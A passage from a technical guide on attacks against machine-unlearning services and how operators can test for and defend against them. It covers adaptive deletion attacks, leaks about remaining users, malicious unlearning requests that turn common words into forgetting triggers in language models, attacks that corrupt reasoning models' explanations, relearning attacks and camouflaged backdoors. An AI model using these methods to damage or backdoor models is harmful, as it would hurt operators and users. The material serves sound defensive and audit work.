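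A perfectly retrained model passes the audit because nobody can use it alone to tell deleted photographs from unseen ones, but an attack that compares it with the old version can still succeed. On all three image datasets for which Fu and colleagues report detailed results, their attack did better against full retraining than against gradient ascent. If an operator ignored the request and left the model unchanged, the comparison would leak nothing because the two versions would be identical. The result of the comparison therefore can't prove whether unlearning worked.

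Xue and colleagues assume that users will have access to both versions of the model so that they can verify their deletions, and the attack requires that access. The operator or an independent auditor can verify the deletions instead and tell the user the result.

### A test before release

The operator can compare the two versions before anyone else can. It needs the deleted photographs, an equal number of retained ones, and several thousand similar photographs that neither version was trained on. It should submit them all to both models through the public interface, with the same rounding and restrictions that customers get, including label-only output if that is all customers see. It should discard the deleted photographs after the test.

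For each photograph, the operator records the probability that each version of the model assigns to the correct label. It then measures how well these probabilities distinguish deleted photographs from unseen ones, and retained photographs from unseen ones. It should do this with the old version alone, the new version alone and the two together. If the new version alone distinguishes deleted photographs from unseen ones, the unlearning may be incomplete. If only the combination does, the release exposes data by letting people compare the two versions. The operator can combine the probabilities as an attacker would by training a small classifier on rehearsed deletions of random photographs.

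An average can hide one badly exposed person, so the operator should also check each requesting user separately. It could mix the woman's fifty photographs with 5,000 unseen ones of the same kinds and rank them all by how much confidence the model lost. By chance, the top 1% would contain about 0.5 of her photographs on average. If it contains twenty, anyone who has her photographs and the model's answers from before and after the update could tell that she asked for a deletion. Repeating the ranking after retraining on the full data with a different random seed would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone. This is too expensive to do every time, but the operator could do it occasionally.

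The operator should decide in advance what test result is acceptable and how long it will delay a release that fails, because the old model still contains the data. During the delay, it can add the next batch of deletions, return less detailed answers or retrain with less overfitting, then repeat the test. If the model's parameters go to another company, the operator should also test whether the deleted data can be reconstructed from the old and new parameter files. For linear regression, algebra already shows that this is possible, so an operator shouldn't hand over exact weights from just before and just after one person's deletion.

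## Handling sequences of requests that adapt to the model

An unlearning service updates its model many times, and an attacker can study each new model before choosing the next deletion request. Researchers call such requests adaptive. Honest people make them too. If someone publishes a method for recognising members of a certain club in the training data, many members will ask for deletion because of what the model reveals about them. An operator therefore can't just refuse adaptive requests, and needs to know which guarantees still hold for them.

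### Why sharded retraining loses its guarantee

Sharded retraining (SISA) gives exact unlearning only if users choose their deletions independently of how the operator assigned the data to shards. Users don't see the assignment, but they can infer it from the model's answers. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a very simple service.

Suppose the training set holds 300 different pictures, each in two copies, and the operator assigns the 600 items at random to three shards. Each shard's model gives the right label for pictures it trained on and a blank answer for all others, and the service returns the majority answer. About 200 pictures have their copies in different shards, so two of the three models give the right label and the service returns it. The other 100 or so have both copies in one shard, so only one model gives the right label and the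 service returns a blank answer.

The attacker now asks the operator to delete both copies of every picture that the service labels correctly. SISA removes them and leaves the other items in their existing shards, so the service gets all 100 remaining pictures wrong. If the operator retrained from scratch instead, the items would be reassigned to shards, and the service would get about 67 of the 100 right. If the attacker had picked 200 pictures before seeing any answers, SISA and full retraining would have been equally accurate on average.

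This attacker has to delete two thirds of the data. In a more realistic test, Gupta and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two or six shards and published all the small models. The attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others more than 50% of the time, and 50% is the rate expected after full retraining. This proves that the guarantee fails, but it doesn't measure harm to users. Modest noise during training was enough to hide the difference, though it reduced accuracy slightly.

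The formal remedy is to add randomness to the vote, so that answers reveal little about the shards. Each answer still reveals something, and the operator must retrain fully, with a new assignment, once the number of answers exceeds

ε² / (8 ε′² ln(1/δ))

where ε′ limits what one answer reveals and ε and δ limit what all of them reveal together. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.000001 and ε′ = 0.01, that is 22 answers. The vote would also need far more shards. With 20 shards and this ε′, a common random voting rule would prefer a unanimous winner to a rival label with no votes by odds of only about 1.1 to 1. Gupta and colleagues admit that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings.

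Full retraining with fresh randomness avoids this problem, as do deterministic methods and methods that draw their random numbers after the request arrives. Gupta and colleagues count certified removal among these methods. In the version described earlier, however, the operator draws the random term b before training and keeps it, so an auditor should ask for a proof that covers adaptive requests.

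### When retraining exposes the people who remain

Even perfect retraining can reveal other people's data over a sequence of deletions. Suppose a service publishes the median of a list of values. Three people hold 3, 8 and 12, and an attacker holds four values of 100 under different accounts. The attacker deletes two of them and sees the median drop from 100 to 12, then deletes the other two and sees it drop to 8, which reveals two of the other people's values.

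| Values in the data | Published median |
|---|---|
| 3, 8, 12, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 |
| 3, 8, 12, 100, 100 | 12 |
| 3, 8, 12 | 8 |

Although every median is correct and the operator has deleted only the attacker's own data, the attacker has learned two values belonging to people who made no deletion requests. A one-time comparison of two models can also expose people who remain, but here the attacker controls what each release reveals. If the operator had processed all four deletions together, the attacker would have seen 8 but not 12.

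The median is an extreme case because it often publishes somebody's exact value. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, acknowledge this and give a second example, clustering, in which the service publishes only averages. Suppose a service sorts the values 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 14 into two groups and publishes each group's average. The groups are (1, 3, 5, 7) and (9, 10, 14), with averages of 4 and 11. The attacker deletes their own value, 14. The upper average falls to 9.5, which is now closer to 7 than the lower average is, so 7 changes groups. The published averages become 3 and about 8.7. An attacker who knows that the lower group shrank from four values to three can calculate

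4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7

which is someone else's value. Cohen and colleagues simulated this attack on random data and recovered several values. Their attacker worked out the group sizes by trying different whole numbers until the equations fitted.

### Reconstructing almost the whole dataset

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few items can reconstruct almost everyone else's data by deleting those items. They chose a task that can be done once with differential privacy, so the leak comes from the deletions and not from the first release.

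The dataset contains ordinary items, which are numbers between 1 and n, and tokens, which carry no information. Each question in a fixed list of n is about how many ordinary items belong to a particular set. The algorithm only has to give approximate answers to one batch of t questions, and the number of tokens determines which batch. It may miscount the tokens by up to k, which leaves room for the noise that differential privacy requires.

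The attacker starts with 3kn/t tokens and deletes them 3k at a time. Each round moves the algorithm to the next batch, so after n/t rounds the attacker has approximate answers to every question on the list. Dwork and Yekhanin showed earlier that such answers are enough to reconstruct nearly all the ordinary items, as long as the typical error is small compared with √n. The attack works on any algorithm that keeps giving accurate answers, regardless of how it unlearns.

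The theorem gives the number of tokens as ω(1), which means the number must eventually pass any fixed limit as n grows, but can grow as slowly as the attacker likes. The number needed for a particular dataset can still be large. By the proof's formulas, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, an attacker would need roughly 66,000 tokens to keep the noise in each answer at a third of √n. This figure is the same for a million ordinary items as for a billion, so the attacker's share of the data can become tiny.

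We can conclude little about ordinary neural networks from this result, because Cohen and colleagues built the task so that deleting tokens would bring up new questions, and photo classifiers have no such mechanism. In a version without the built-in list of questions, the attacker needs about 3n² items to reconstruct a dataset of n/2. The theorem does disprove the general claim that perfect retraining protects the people whose data remains. For image classifiers, the relevant evidence is experimental, such as the tests by Xue and colleagues.

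### A guarantee for people who didn't ask for deletion

Cohen and colleagues propose a guarantee they call "undeleted-safe". Let A(D) be the first release and y₁, …, y_k the deleted items. There must be a procedure, Sim, that can imitate all the later releases from the first release and the deleted items alone:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, y_k))

An attacker who has the first release and the deleted items then learns nothing more about other people from the updates. Stronger versions of the definition let the attacker see earlier releases before choosing the order of the deletions or which items to control.

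A published sum passes this test. The seven values above sum to 423, and the total falls to 223 and then 23 as the attacker withdraws two pairs of 100s. Anyone could calculate both later totals from 423 and the deleted values. The exact median fails, because nobody could work out the new median of 12 from a first median of 100 and two deleted 100s.

The definition also permits a bulletin board where people post and remove messages, and learning methods that use only a fixed set of counts. An operator can add noise to each count once, publish it, and then subtract deleted items exactly, so the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. But the difference between two successive counts shows exactly what the departing person contributed. Protecting that person too would require noise that covers the whole series of releases, and for sums the error must then grow with the logarithm of the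 number of deletions.

An operator needs a separate guarantee for people who request deletion, because a service can meet this definition without removing their influence. A service that publishes one model and ignores every deletion request would meet it. So would one that publishes its parameters and unlearns by gradient ascent on the forget set alone, since anyone with the old parameters and the deleted photographs could compute the update.

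### Leaks through other people's reactions and stored computations

What other users do can also expose people who leave. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, consider an attacker who sees only the releases after a deletion but knows how users tend to react to the model. Suppose a service publishes the sum of three records, which are either (−2, −1, 2) or (−2, 1, 2). If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative value leaves; otherwise, everyone with a positive value leaves. In the first case, the sum is −1, two people leave, and the new sum is 2. In the second, the sum is 1, two people leave, and the new sum is −2. The new sum therefore shows whether the middle record was −1 or 1, even though the operator deleted that record and recalculated the sum exactly.

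Corrections can have a similar effect. In one proof, the attacker replaces randomly chosen records with copies of the published median. When the owner of the original value deletes it, the copies keep the median unchanged. After nine such replacements, the next release reveals the deleted value with a probability of at least 99%. The proof assumes that the attacker can edit other people's records, which a real service should prevent. It still shows why an operator should check whether new uploads copy something the service has just published.

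Chourasia and Shah also prove that data stored between deletions can leak a deleted record even when requests aren't adaptive. Many unlearning methods save partial computations to make the next deletion faster. Suppose a deleted record was either 0 or 1, a trace of it survives in the saved computations, and the service publishes a coin toss with each release. The toss would be fair if the service had retrained without the record, but the trace makes heads come up 52.5% of the time for a 1 and 47.5% for a 0. Each release on its own is very close to what retraining would produce, with an ε of about 0.05. But after 2,000 releases, someone who guesses 1 if most tosses were heads and 0 if most were tails will be right about 99% of the time.

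An auditor should therefore ask whether a guarantee covers everything the algorithm stores or only what it publishes. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) makes this distinction. The second, weaker kind of guarantee allows faster deletion but may leave traces of deleted data in caches. With SISA, the operator has to discard every saved model trained on the deleted item, including those no longer used to answer queries.

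Chourasia and Shah propose a method with no hidden stored state. After each deletion, the operator continues training the published model on the remaining data and adds noise at every step. The noise gradually erases the deleted record and also limits what the model reveals about the others. If the guarantee for requests fixed in advance is ε_dd and the privacy guarantee for remaining records is ε_dp, the guarantee against someone who chooses requests after seeing p releases is

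ε_dd + p ε_dp

With ε_dd = 0.1, ε_dp = 0.5 and ten releases, the total is 5.1, which is too large for the bound on membership inference to be informative. The method can therefore support a long series of adaptive requests only if each release reveals very little.

Cohen and colleagues object that this guarantee considers each release separately. Suppose a service first publishes a random two-digit number and then publishes the last two digits of that number plus the deleted value. Either release alone looks random, but anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second to find the last two digits of the deleted value. They also object that the definition was not written to protect people whose data remains, and that it rules out useful services such as exact sums.

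### How much an attacker gains by watching the updates

Cianfarani and Cohen separate two advantages that users who request deletions may have: seeing each update before choosing the next deletion, and knowing the rest of the training data and coordinating. In a simplified learning task with full retraining, users who know all the data gain nothing from watching the updates, because they can work out the most harmful set of deletions beforehand. In one constructed case, users who know only their own data and the model can do at least 6.4% more damage by adapting. Knowing everyone's data can increase the damage by at least half.

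Their experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images appear to show a much larger benefit from adapting. The researchers deleted 9,000 images in nine batches and retrained the model after each batch. Final accuracy was 83.2% when they deleted images at random, 81.6% when they ranked the images once by estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the most valuable, and 62.7% when they repeated the ranking as images were deleted.

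But this attacker knows the whole training set and could rehearse the same deletions on a private copy of the model, so hiding the operator's updates wouldn't prevent the damage. Two simpler strategies, which need only the model and the user's own data, delete either the images the model is most confident about or those most exposed to membership inference. Neither did noticeably better when it adapted to retrained models. These results come from four trials on one dataset, and the attacker deleted 36% of the training data. They justify monitoring for coordinated deletions, but they don't show that ordinary users can do much harm by watching the model.

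### What to log, limit and promise

For each request, the operator should record the account, the time, the model version then in service and the earlier versions that the account had queried. It should also record which deletions went into each release, when it last reassigned the shards and which caches it has rebuilt. The log needs only the record numbers of deleted photographs, not copies. The operator should look more closely at a run of small deletions from linked accounts if each comes shortly after a burst of queries to a new version. This pattern doesn't prove an attack, because an honest person may also check the model, delete a few photographs and check again.

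The operator should mainly limit releases, because each new version gives an adaptive attacker another observation. Fixed schedules, mixed batches, and keeping the small models and their vote counts private therefore help. The operator should reassign all data to shards at each full retraining and rebuild any caches from the retained data. For published statistics, sums and counts that start with noise are safer than exact medians.

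Gupta and colleagues recommend that companies publish the parameters of any deletion guarantee, because a weak guarantee can sound like a strong one. Companies should also say whom the guarantee protects, since definitions differ on this.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive unlearning, Gupta and colleagues | The updated model resembles a retrained one, even if requests depend on earlier releases | Anything that retraining itself reveals |
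| Data deletion, Chourasia and Shah | Releases after a deletion reveal little about the deleted record | Comparisons with releases from before the deletion |
| Undeleted-safe, Cohen and colleagues | Updates reveal nothing more about the people who remain | The first release, the people who leave, and whether deletion took place |
| Differential privacy for all releases together | The whole series reveals little about any one record | Accuracy, which may suffer as releases add up |

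The statement should also specify what the operator publishes, how many releases the guarantee covers and whether it applies to stored data. For example, a company that uses SISA and fully retrains every month could promise that each update matches full retraining for requests that don't depend on the model's answers. For adaptive requests, it could promise this only at the monthly retraining, when it reassigns all the data and discards the old models.

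## Handling requests to language models

A company that fully retrains its model every month can base its promises about deletion on that retraining, but large language models and their training data are usually too big for this. Their operators fine-tune the existing model instead, so all the attacks in this section target approximate unlearning methods.

Requests to language models also differ because what a model has learned about a person may come from hundreds of web pages that other people wrote, so the person has no upload to point to. *From Anchors to Supervision* points out that most methods assume the requesting user will supply the text to unlearn. An operator can search its training data for a whole article and unlearn the stored copy, as it would with a photograph. But a fact about a person appears in many wordings, and the submitted passage may match none of them.

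Most of the experiments use one of these methods:

- Gradient difference (GD) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent that limits how far the model moves from its original state.
- "I don't know" training (IDK) teaches the model to give that reply to questions about the forget set.

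### Ordinary words that trigger forgetting

Passages in a deletion request contain common words as well as names. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, show how an attacker can exploit this. The training loss on a text x₁, …, x_T is

L(x) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Gradient ascent raises this loss. In one of their examples, the operator unlearns a sentence that begins "The author of Watermelon on the Moon". One term in the sum lowers the probability of "Watermelon" after "The author of", so the update changes how the model responds to three ordinary words. Nothing in the formula limits the effect to the book.

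Earlier research found that forgotten text in a prompt triggers unlearned models to respond as if they don't know the answer. If a user asks about a forgotten book and the Eiffel Tower in one message, the model may fail to answer either question. The attacker tries to turn a common word such as "please" into the same kind of trigger by rewording about a third of the items in the deletion request to include it. In the main experiments, the added words made up only about 2% of the tokens.

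Ren and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned two models on the whole set and then unlearned 10% of it. The table shows the average share of each correct answer's wording that the model reproduced, for questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. The last column shows results for the attack with the researchers' remedy in place.

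| Model and method | Plain questions: honest request → attack | Questions with the added word: honest request → attack | Attack with remedy: plain / added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, GD | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, IDK | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B, GD | 0.43 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.22 |
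| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, IDK | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.37 |

An operator who tested only plain questions would see almost no sign of the attack. The damage varied a lot between runs. For LLaMA with GD, the standard deviation over five runs exceeded the average score of 0.16. The attack was weaker when the researchers unlearned real celebrities, whom the models already knew from their original training. In those tests, scores on questions with the added word fell by 15% to 51%.

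The remedy, scope-aware unlearning, adds a term to the unlearning loss. The operator joins a prompt from the forget set to an unrelated question from the retain set and trains the model to answer the unrelated question correctly. The model learns that a signal to forget doesn't apply to the rest of the message, so the operator doesn't have to guess which word the attacker chose.

On LLaMA, the remedy almost completely undid the attack, but in one case, with GD, the model also forgot less, scoring 0.20 on the forget set with the remedy and 0.01 without it. On Mistral, the remedy restored only part of the lost accuracy, and with NPO it lowered the score on plain questions from 0.58 to 0.44. The researchers used strengths from 2 to 40 for the extra term, so an operator will probably need to tune it for each model and method.

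Two simpler defences did worse. Removing the passages with the highest loss barely helped, because the reworded passages read naturally. Further fine-tuning on clean text weakened the attack on LLaMA but also raised scores on the forget set. Ren and colleagues didn't test counting common words. A word that appears in a third of the submitted questions might stand out, although an attacker could spread the effect over several words. The operator can also repeat its usual test questions with polite phrases and common connecting words added.

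Honest requests can cause similar problems. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes unlearned models that do poorly on general questions containing words from the forget set, and compares unlearning to accidentally planting a backdoor. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that unlearning can remove harmless knowledge without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Operators therefore need to test models on questions close to the subject of each request as well as on general benchmarks.

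### Requests that change a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people often read those steps to judge whether the answer is right. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies deletion requests that make such a model give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

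The attacker first writes the false reasoning and answers they want for a set of target questions. Let J measure how likely the model is to produce them. If the operator unlearns training items s₁, …, sₘ by a gradient-ascent step of size η, J changes by about

η ∇J · Σ ∇ℓ(sᵢ)

where ℓ is the training loss on one item. The attacker can therefore score every item by how far its gradient points in the same direction as ∇J and request the deletion of the highest scorers. A long explanation spreads this signal over many tokens, so the attacker gives extra weight to a few influential words. Without enough of this pressure, the model may change its answer but still give reasons for the correct one.

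In the main experiments, two models with seven and eight billion parameters classified short texts as positive or negative. Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% to 5% of the training data, then tested 20 target texts that the models had previously classified correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer was wrong and another language model rated the reasoning as coherent with that answer. In one example, the updated model classified a negative text as positive and cited the word "superior" as evidence.

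Deleting selected genuine training items worked better than deleting random ones at every request size. Adding a short crafted string to the items worked even better, and in one test with 5% of the data it succeeded three times as often as adding a random string. However, there were only 20 targets, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points.

Another version of the attack damages the reasoning but not the answers. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the reasoning score fell by about 40% when the operator unlearned 2% of the data and by about 70% when it unlearned 10%, while the answers scored at least as well as before. Chen and colleagues also attacked ordinary language models. When they unlearned selected TOFU items from Mistral with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal signals for the forgotten text, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer the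 target questions. Random deletions reduced that ability by about 38%. These measurements cover only the attacker's targets, so they don't show whether the models also failed elsewhere, where an operator would be more likely to notice.

The paper calls the version with genuine items an "exact unlearning attack", but "exact" refers to the unaltered items, and the unlearning was approximate in every test. In the black-box version, the attacker picks items using a substitute model and a different dataset, then asks the operator to unlearn them. The paper reports that this transferred well between models, but it scales the success rates to the best result, so the actual rates are unclear. The submitted items came from the attacker's own dataset, so an operator who checked them against the training data could have refused them.

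Ren and colleagues presented malicious unlearning attacks on language models at NeurIPS in 2025, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to write that nobody had studied such attacks before them. Chen and colleagues also claim to be the first to study these attacks on reasoning models, which may still be true because Ren and colleagues tested only ordinary language models.

### Damaging a subject that nobody named

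*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no crafted text or planted data. The attacker asks the operator to unlearn one set of subjects in order to damage the model's knowledge of another. The attack works because a language model stores far more subjects than it has separate internal directions, so unrelated subjects can share directions. An update that erases one subject then disturbs others that share its directions.

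The attacker looks for subjects whose internal representations overlap strongly with the target's and whose removal the service would accept. If the model's weights are open, the attacker can measure this overlap directly. Otherwise, they measure it on another model from the same family. The names in the request need not resemble the target, so a human reviewer would have little reason to suspect an attack.

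In the experiments, the attacker could choose from up to 100,000 subjects in Wikidata, a public database. The targets were general subjects, medical terms and demographic groups. Another language model graded answers about each subject from 0 to 1. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average score for the demographic groups from 0.85 to 0.28, although nobody had asked the operator to remove them. Some of the damaged answers fluently described an unrelated film or game.

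Across two models, three kinds of target and two unlearning methods, the targets lost 0.33 points on average and unrelated subjects lost 0.08. When the same number of removals were chosen at random, the targets lost only 0.05. This is good evidence that the choice of subjects matters, but the comparison did not control for how thoroughly the model forgot what was removed.

When Li and colleagues attacked a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a smaller Qwen model to pick the subjects to remove, the targets' scores fell by between 0.09 and 0.17 points. The attack therefore works without access to the larger model's parameters, but the attacker needs the right to remove many subjects. LLaMA's scores for demographic groups fell by 0.12 with one removal per target and by 0.42 with sixteen. Requiring proof of identity or ownership for every name would make the attack much harder, though colluding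 users could still each submit a valid request.

The damage to the targets rose and fell with the intended forgetting, so unlearning less aggressively doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues instead propose that the operator keep a list of protected subjects, check which of them overlap with each request, and retrain the model on those after unlearning. Their method also pushes the shared representations apart and keeps suppressing the requested subjects. It raised LLaMA's score for the demographic groups from 0.28 back to 0.78.

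However, the repair can undo part of the deletion. For general subjects on LLaMA with NPO, unlearning lowered the score of the requested subjects from 0.83 to 0.29, and the repair raised it to 0.59, reversing more than half of the drop. The operator therefore has to repeat the deletion test after the repair and may need to choose between a damaged protected subject and an incomplete deletion.

A simpler check is to ask the model about protected subjects before and after an update. In one comparison, this check flagged 82% to 95% of the overlapping targets using three kinds of question and 65% to 75% using one. Some of the targets it didn't flag may not have been damaged, because overlap indicates only a risk of damage.

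### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

After an update, a language model may seem to have forgotten something that its parameters still hold. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows that the party carrying out the unlearning can cause this deliberately, by leaving a hidden way to restore the forgotten behaviour in a model that passes ordinary tests.

Deleted knowledge can return without such preparation. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text related to the deleted material. Their attacker doesn't have the original model or the complete forget set, but must be able to fine-tune the unlearned model, either by downloading its parameters or through a paid fine-tuning service.

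One experiment used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn 200 TOFU questions and answers about ten invented authors. The model was then fine-tuned on some of these items, excluding any that mentioned one chosen book by each author, and it could again name the chosen books. In a similar test, fine-tuning on passages that never mentioned a Harry Potter character brought back her name. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning. Fine-tuning on general information about a novel's main characters, written by another language model, was also enough to bring back memorised sentences from the novel.

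Later work suggests that the problem persists. In *SUA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked models that handle both images and text and found that unlearned knowledge consistently reappeared. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on text about other invented authors, the average score on the forget set rose from about 0.09 to 0.34 on LLaMA and from 0.03 to 0.30 on Mistral. These increases are harder to interpret because the extra training also taught the models how TOFU answers are usually phrased, so they could have matched some of the correct wording without recovering any facts.

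*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) tries to make unlearning more durable with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where small later changes have little effect on the loss. But in tests for *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a model unlearned using NPO with this addition lost almost all its knowledge of the retained text after enough updates. An operator should therefore test both the forgotten and the retained knowledge after fine-tuning.

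Auditors can also wrongly conclude that a model retains deleted text. Some audits search for input values that make the model produce the text. These values, called soft tokens, don't correspond to any word. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single soft token could elicit 150 random tokens and ten could elicit over 400. The search itself can supply the text, so recovering a passage this way doesn't prove that the model remembered it.

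A fair test of unlearning compares the model with one that never learned the material. The operator can invent 50 facts, fine-tune one copy of its model on them, and then unlearn them by its usual method. It then fine-tunes both this copy and an untouched one on the same related text, which leaves out the answers. If the first copy then gives 30 of the facts and the untouched copy gives 2, the unlearning method is hiding knowledge rather than removing it. An operator that publishes its model or sells fine-tuning should run this test before relying on the method.

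### What the removal itself reveals

Knowledge that returns after fine-tuning was never fully removed. As with classifiers, comparing the old and new models can expose a deletion even if the removal was complete. Li and colleagues mention this leak but report no measurements of it on language models, and the results for classifiers don't show how large the leak is for text.

The simplest way to find out who requested deletion is to compare a model's answers before and after unlearning. Suppose someone asks both versions about 1,000 local officials. The old version answers correctly about 40 of them, and the new one gives the same answers for 39 but replies "I don't know" about the other. That official has probably requested deletion, and the old version's answers reveal the information it held about them. With IDK training, the new version alone may be enough, if its refusal differs noticeably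 from its replies about people who weren't in its training data.

More unlearning would make this leak worse, because it would change the model's answers about the official even more. The operator should instead check whether the new model's replies about deleted people resemble its replies about people who were never in its training data. Batching deletions and withdrawing the old version also help, with the same limits as for classifiers.

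### Letting users name only the subject

*From Anchors to Supervision*, published in April 2026, proposes that users submit only a name or a short description. The operator then uses a method called MAGE to build the forget set from the model's own answers. MAGE asks the model about the person many times and keeps the names and events that appear often. It uses these to ask further questions, and links related items in a graph. It then samples paths through the graph and has the model turn them into questions and answers to unlearn. It also writes questions about related people whose information the model should retain.

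The next table shows results on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Its own forget sets were written using Wikipedia and a stronger language model. "Related people" are those the model should still know about, and the last column shows results on a general knowledge quiz.

| Unlearning method and forget set | Target person (lower is better) | Related people | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
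| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent, benchmark's set | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| GD, benchmark's set | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| GD, MAGE | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| NPO, benchmark's set | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The MAGE paper claims that the method preserves the model's overall usefulness, but these scores don't support that for NPO. NPO lost more than half of its general knowledge score, although its score on another broad exam changed by only about one percentage point. Part of the loss comes from stronger forgetting, but gradient ascent with MAGE did worse on general knowledge than GD with the benchmark's set, even though both forgot the target about equally well.

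Name-only requests would stop attackers from adding common words or crafted strings to a passage. They would also stop users from choosing which training items to delete, which the attack on reasoning models requires. Honest users would no longer have to upload the private text they want removed. Name-only requests wouldn't stop the attack by Li and colleagues, which uses only names in its requests, although nobody has tested that attack against MAGE.

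Building the forget set from the model's answers also creates new risks. MAGE takes frequent answers as strongly memorized without checking whether they are true, so a repeated mistake can direct the unlearning at the wrong person. If the description of a person is vague, unlearning may also remove information about others with the same name. The model may omit rare facts when questioned but could still produce them after fine-tuning. An attacker who has published many pages linking a rival to the attacker's own name might get the rival's information into the forget set. The generated questions could also repeat the same ordinary phrases and accidentally cause the same damage as Ren and colleagues' attack.

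An operator can reduce these errors by reviewing the generated questions before using them. It should confirm that the requesting user is the person named or has authority to act for them, and let that user flag facts about someone else with the same name. If the operator has the training text, it can search that text for rare facts that the model didn't mention. The generated file contains personal data, so the operator should delete it after testing the updated model.

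## Reviewing the whole service and recovering from an attack

Most of the checks described so far cover one step of the service. An attacker who uploads data, queries the model and requests deletions can pass each of these checks, because the uploads look ordinary, tests on the first model find nothing wrong and the deletion requests are genuine. To find such an attack, the operator has to link the same person's uploads, queries and deletion requests.

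Liu and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after unlearning. Before unlearning, the operator examines requests. During unlearning, it watches how the model changes and stops if something looks wrong. Afterwards, it repairs the damage or limits what the updated model reveals. They note that checks on requests must be designed for particular attacks, while the later defences can work against both direct and preconditioned attacks. An operator who can run only a few defences should therefore start with tests of the updated model. The survey's summary of attacks lists no defence for more than a third of its entries, including camouflaged poisoning.

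### An audit in all three roles

An auditor can attack a private copy of the service while the operator's staff run their normal checks. The staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor.

1. The auditor opens twenty accounts. Ten behave honestly, and ten upload poison and camouflage for a harmless trigger while staying within the upload limits.
2. The operator screens the uploads, trains the model and tests it as usual. The auditor saves the model's answers to a fixed set of photographs.
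3. The auditor submits requests that the service shouldn't carry out as they stand: one for an altered photograph, one for somebody else's photograph and one for a photograph already deleted.
4. The attacking accounts ask for their camouflage to be deleted in small groups over several releases. The honest accounts request ordinary deletions at the same time.
5. After each release, the auditor tries the trigger, measures accuracy for each class, and compares new answers with saved ones to guess what the honest accounts deleted.
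6. The auditor shows the operator a tenth of the poison and asks it to find the rest and restore a clean model.

The auditor records which check raised an alarm at each step and whether anyone acted on it. The test includes honest accounts to catch a service that stops attacks by refusing every deletion. There are too few of these accounts to measure the false alarm rate well. Even if 100 honest requests raise no alarms, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 300 false alarms in 10,000 requests. The auditor can get a larger sample by simulating deletion requests for randomly chosen photographs.

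The auditor should also test whether the unlearning method removes data's influence. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a test for this that needs only one training run. Before training, the auditor adds random noise to some correctly labelled images and keeps a record of it. After the operator has unlearned those images, the auditor calculates for each one

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε ‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise, ε its standard deviation, and g the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. If no influence remains, I behaves like a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 750 images, the average should then be within about 0.07 of zero 95% of the time, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence of incomplete unlearning. None of the eight approximate methods they tested on CIFAR-10 fully passed. The auditor needs access to the model's parameters and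 has to plan the test before training.

### Attacks and the checks that apply

| Attack | Phases used | Access needed | First visible | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged poison for one target (Di and colleagues) | Training, unlearning | Uploads, the target image, data like the training set | Updated model's answer on one image | Upload limits, gradient outliers | Poison spread over many accounts |
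| Backdoor hidden by camouflage (BAU, UBA-Inf, *ReVeil*) | Training, unlearning | Uploads; also a substitute model for UBA-Inf | Updated model's labels for the deleted images | Counting those labels, Neural Cleanse | Very small requests, triggers such as Narcissus |
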